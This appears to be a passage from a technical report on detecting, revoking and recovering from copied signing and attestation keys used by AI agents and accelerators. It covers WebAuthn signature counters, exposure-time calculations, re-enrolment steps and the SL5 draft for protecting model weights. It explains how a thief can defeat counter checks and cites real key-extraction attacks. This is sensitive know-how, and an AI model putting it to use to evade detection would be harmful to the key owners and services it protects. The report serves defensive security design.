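A signature counter can reveal that two devices are using the same key. The device sends a number with each login and increases it every time, and the service stores the last number it accepted. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the standard behind passkeys, treats a number that has not increased as a sign that the key may have been copied.

Suppose a thief copies a key when its counter is at 100. The original continues to log in and reaches 120. What happens next depends on which number the copy uses:

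| Login | Number stored by the service | Number in the login | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy continues from 100 | 120 | 101 | mismatch, copy caught |
| Copy skips ahead instead | 120 | 121 | accepted |
| Original logs in after that | 121 | 121 | mismatch, original rejected |

A thief who can write software for the copy can set its counter to any number, including one ahead of the original's. The mismatch then appears when the original next logs in. W3C therefore warns that a mismatch does not show whether the current login came from the copy or the original.

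The service's response to a counter mismatch matters more than the check itself. ImperialViolet's *Signature counters* (2023), a blog post by Adam Langley, who contributed to the W3C standard, argues that the service must lock the account and investigate. If it only rejects the login, the thief increases the number and tries again, and the real user also tries again, assuming the fault was temporary. Langley found that websites that check counters treat a mismatch as a temporary error, and he had never heard of a counter catching an attack. Ganesan's design is stricter and revokes the key.

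Counters may work better for agents than for people, because an agent that logs in every few minutes will soon reveal a copy whose count has moved ahead of its own. But an agent may also send several logins at once. If login 122 arrives before login 121, the service detects a mismatch even though nobody has copied the key. The agent could avoid this by finishing each login before starting the next.

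A counter detects nothing in several situations:

- The original never logs in again, perhaps because its task has finished, and the copy always uses a higher number.
- The original's number has moved ahead. Many security keys have one counter for all websites. If a copy signs as 121 at one site while the original logs in at three others, the original returns to the first site with 124, which looks normal.
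- Malware or a relay uses the genuine chip, so the counter increases as usual.
- The device has no counter and always sends zero, as synced passkeys do.
- The verifier has never dealt with the original and has no earlier number to compare, which is often the case when a customer receives a forged attestation report.

Poor software can also weaken the check. Firstyear (2021) warned the standard's developers that a service might store a counter value lower than the one it already had. In the example above, a service that replaced 120 with 101 would accept 102 and 103 from the copy until the original next logged in. The developers of Shibboleth, a widely used login system, have considered turning off counter updates by default. *Change signature counter update flag to false by default* calls the security benefit "tenuous" and points out that synced passkeys do not use counters. Turning off updates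 is reasonable for a public website, but an agent with a device-bound key is one of the few cases where a counter could be useful.

### Other signs of a copy

A service can also look for logins that one machine could not have made. If an agent's key signs a login from Frankfurt and another from Singapore five minutes later, the machine cannot have travelled the 10,000 km or so between them. Simultaneous sessions are also suspicious if the agent should have only one. NIST lists location, network address, timing and patterns of use among the things a service may monitor, and notes that most of them affect privacy.

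Location is easier to check for a server that never moves than for a person's phone. But a thief can send traffic through a computer near the real server, or through the server itself if they still have access to it. Legitimate agents also change address when a cloud company moves their work to another site.

When a service suspects fraud, NIST suggests asking the user to log in again, ending the session or alerting staff. Asking for a new login doesn't help if the key has been copied, because the thief can sign the new challenge too. The service needs to ask for a different credential, such as the approver's passkey.

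Ganesan's design offers another way to detect a copied key. The authenticator, the service that holds the agent's keys, records every action it signs or refuses. It signs these records with a separate evidence key and includes a hash of the previous record in each new one, so removing a record breaks the chain. If a website's logs contain a login that the authenticator never recorded, the signature probably came from somewhere else. This comparison can expose a copy even if its counter values are plausible. It would not expose malware that caused the authenticator to sign, because the authenticator would have recorded that action too.

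Copied attestation keys are harder to notice because different customers verify the reports. One customer may see a server's key in use in Frankfurt and another in Singapore, but neither has a reason to be suspicious unless they compare what they saw. A stolen issuer's signing key is even more dangerous. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Ryan Galluzzo of NIST explains that a thief can use it to sign login tokens that look legitimate, which makes the attack much harder to detect.

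### Revocation lists and online checks

An issuer can tell verifiers about a stolen key in two main ways. It can publish a signed list of revoked certificates, which verifiers download periodically, or run an online status service, which verifiers ask about one certificate at a time. Verifiers can check a downloaded list without connecting to the issuer, but it is only as current as the last download. The online service can give an up-to-date answer, but the verifier has to be able to reach it.

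Nvidia has run an online service for checking whether H100 certificates have been revoked since July 2023, according to Nvidia's *Releases*. The service's answer should include a random number chosen by the verifier, so that an attacker can't replay an answer from before a certificate was revoked. The verifier must also check the answer's signature. The sample command in Nvidia's *API Documentation* turns off both checks, so it is useful for seeing what an answer looks like but not for deciding whether to trust a GPU.

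An online check can still use outdated information. Nvidia's *OCSP Client* describes software that can store responses for a chosen number of seconds, which saves time but delays detection of a revocation. Outdated revocation lists cause the same problem. The sample verification tool that came with the TEE.fail researchers' bot still accepted the bot's forgeries after Intel had revoked the key.

Login keys based on the W3C standard have no central revocation list. NIST explains that each service has its own key for the user. If an agent has keys at 12 services, somebody has to remove 12 public keys. NIST suggests logging in through one central account, which leaves fewer keys to revoke. Ganesan's authenticator can receive a signal from that central account and destroy the agent's private keys. This stops the genuine agent but not a copy on the thief's computer, so the services still have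 to reject the old public keys.

### How long a stolen key keeps working

A verifier's delay is only one part of the time for which a stolen key is useful. In the worst case, the total is

exposure = discovery + revocation + update + token lifetime

Discovery is the time until somebody notices the theft, and revocation is the time the issuer then takes to act. The update delay is the age of the verifier's information. A thief who logs in just before the verifier learns of the revocation can then use the last token until it expires, unless the service cancels it. Some illustrative figures show how these delays add up:

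| | Slow discovery, daily list | Slow discovery, online check | Quick discovery, daily list | Quick discovery, online check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 20 days | 20 days | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Revocation | 6 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Update | 24 hours | 5 minutes | 24 hours | 5 minutes |
| Token lifetime | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Total exposure | 21 days 7 hours | 20 days 7 hours 5 minutes | 32 hours | 8 hours 5 minutes |

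The online check saves almost a day in both cases. That is about 75% of the total if the owner discovers the theft quickly, but only 5% if discovery takes 20 days. An organisation that cannot detect copies therefore gains little from faster revocation.

Expiry limits how long a thief can use a copied key, even if nobody notices the theft. Ganesan's cloud keys last for one task. If a task takes two hours and tokens last one hour, a copied key gives at most three hours of access, because a token issued just before the task ends lasts another hour. This limit holds provided the thief cannot enrol another key. Android's Remote Key Provisioning uses the same principle with certificates that last up to two months. A key fused into a chip can expire this way only if the manufacturer keeps issuing new certificates for it.

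### Why a patch is not enough

A patch can close the hole through which a key leaked, but it does not remove the thief's copy. Whether the chip can be trusted again depends on what the thief took:

| What the thief copied | Effect of a patch | What else the owner and verifiers must do |
|---|---|---|
| A login key created in the chip | none on the copied key | create a new key and reject the old one |
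| An attestation key derived from firmware | the chip derives a new key | reject the old firmware version |
| A secret or identity key in the chip's fuses | none on the copied secret | revoke the chip's certificate and usually replace the chip |
| A certificate issuer's key | none on the copied key | replace the issuer's certificate and every certificate that depends on it |

A thief who has only the attestation key cannot calculate its replacement, but one who has the root secret can derive each new key just as the chip does. An update would not replace a stolen H100 device identity key either, since Gu and colleagues describe it as unchangeable. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that users with a revoked GPU certificate stop using the device or software and get a replacement. Some Intel servers can instead create new platform keys through a factory reset, but verifiers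 still have to reject the old ones.

Rejecting old firmware can be difficult if many customers have not updated. CyberLink's PowerDVD, a Blu-ray player program, used Intel's SGX to protect the discs' decryption keys. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* reports that PowerDVD accepted out-of-date machines because making users install firmware updates was impractical. The researchers extracted attestation keys from one of those machines. Patches existed, but an attacker could choose a machine without them.

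### Enrolling again

After a theft, the owner and the service have to replace the key without letting the thief enrol one too:

1. The service suspends the old public key and cancels its sessions and tokens.
2. The owner finds out how the key leaked. If an intruder is still on the machine, or the firmware still has the flaw, the new key could leak in the same way.
3. The owner decides whether to keep the chip, depending on what the thief copied.
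4. The chip generates a new key pair. The owner authorises it with a different credential, never with the suspect key.
5. The service looks for other keys that the thief may have added to the account and removes them.
6. The owner reviews everything the old key signed since the last time it was certainly safe.

NIST's rules support several of these steps. They require the issuer to notify the account holder of each new key through a separate channel, which gives the real owner a chance to notice a thief's key. A service may suspend a key while it investigates, but NIST says it should reactivate the key only after the owner has logged in with another valid credential. NIST also considers that leaving a compromised key active usually does more harm than cancelling a good one by mistake.

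The last step often takes the longest because the owner has to compare each signed action with other evidence, such as the authenticator's records. Revoking the key also does not recover data the thief has already read.

### What the SL5 standard requires

The strictest published requirements for AI accelerators come from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* how a company could protect its most valuable models from the most capable governments. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Version 0.1, from March, is a preliminary draft and has no legal force.

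Under the draft, those models stay in isolated areas called Weight Enclaves, on a network with no outside connections. Each accelerator there must store its keys in a dedicated secure element that the host computer cannot access. Accelerators must use these keys to prove their identity and must authenticate one another before they exchange data, without relying on the host. Two people must approve operations on the models or on the keys that protect them, and the draft suggests dividing secrets so that neither can act alone.

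NIST's guidelines and the SL5 draft serve different purposes, but a comparison shows how much further the draft goes on physical protection:

| | NIST's highest assurance level | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | people logging in to federal services | AI accelerators in Weight Enclaves |
| Where keys must be | a separate device or protected hardware, such as a TPM | a dedicated secure element in the accelerator |
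| Physical attacks | independent testing recommended | tamper protection required wherever sensitive data is unencrypted |
| A copied key | prompt suspension or cancellation required | no specific requirement |

Buyers have to put the hardware requirements in their contracts and test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The tests should confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestations are valid and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current products do not meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, relies on a CPU's TEE for memory isolation. New features can take years because designers have to include them before manufacturing begins.

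The draft calls a fused identity key an accelerator's "unforgeable identity", which is too strong. Researchers have extracted the root secret of an AMD server processor using software alone, and the attackers the draft considers would have far greater resources. The draft also gives keys "embedded during manufacturing" as an example without requiring the chip to generate them itself, so a factory could keep copies.

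The draft omits rules for revoking a copied identity partly on purpose, because this version covers only measures that need years of preparation, and later versions will add others. But replacing a fused key also needs years of preparation. A chip can recover from a stolen identity only if its designers gave it a spare secret, or a safe way to create a new one, before it was manufactured. The draft could usefully require this in the same contracts that specify the secure element.

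A verifier inside the isolated network cannot contact Nvidia's online status service, so staff would have to bring in revocation information by hand, and the age of that information would add to the exposure time. But a thief outside the network could not easily use a copied key inside it.

### Failed hardware, vendors and false alarms

A non-exportable key has no backup, so if the chip fails, the identity is lost. NIST recommends that users have at least two ways to log in. A company could enrol two servers for an important agent, each with its own key, so that one can take over from the other. This gives a thief a second key to target, and the company also has to protect the recovery process. If an administrator can enrol a replacement server after a single phone call, a thief may find it easier to impersonate the administrator than to attack the chip.

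Online checks also make a company dependent on the vendor's service. If Nvidia's GPU verification service is slow or unavailable, Intel's combined CPU and GPU service will not issue an attestation result. A long delay can also cause the customer's challenge to expire before the answer arrives. In August 2025, Nvidia changed how clients identify themselves to its status service, which broke compatibility with older versions. A verifier that cannot get an answer must either refuse genuine machines or accept ones that may have been revoked. Refusing is safer when model weights are being released, while a less sensitive service might accept a recent stored answer for an hour or so.

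False alarms are another problem. Nvidia's memory repairs, for example, made some genuine GPUs fail attestation. Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. If 2,000 agents each log in 50 times a day and the service wrongly flags one login in 1,000, staff will receive 100 false alarms a day. If a copy also logs in once that day and the service flags it, only one of the 101 alarms will be real.

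Locking every flagged account would stop the copy but could also stop up to 100 legitimate agents. A service could instead block only dangerous actions until a human approves them with a separate key, and lock the account if there is a second sign of copying. The thief would keep some access until then, so this approach suits only agents with narrow ordinary permissions.
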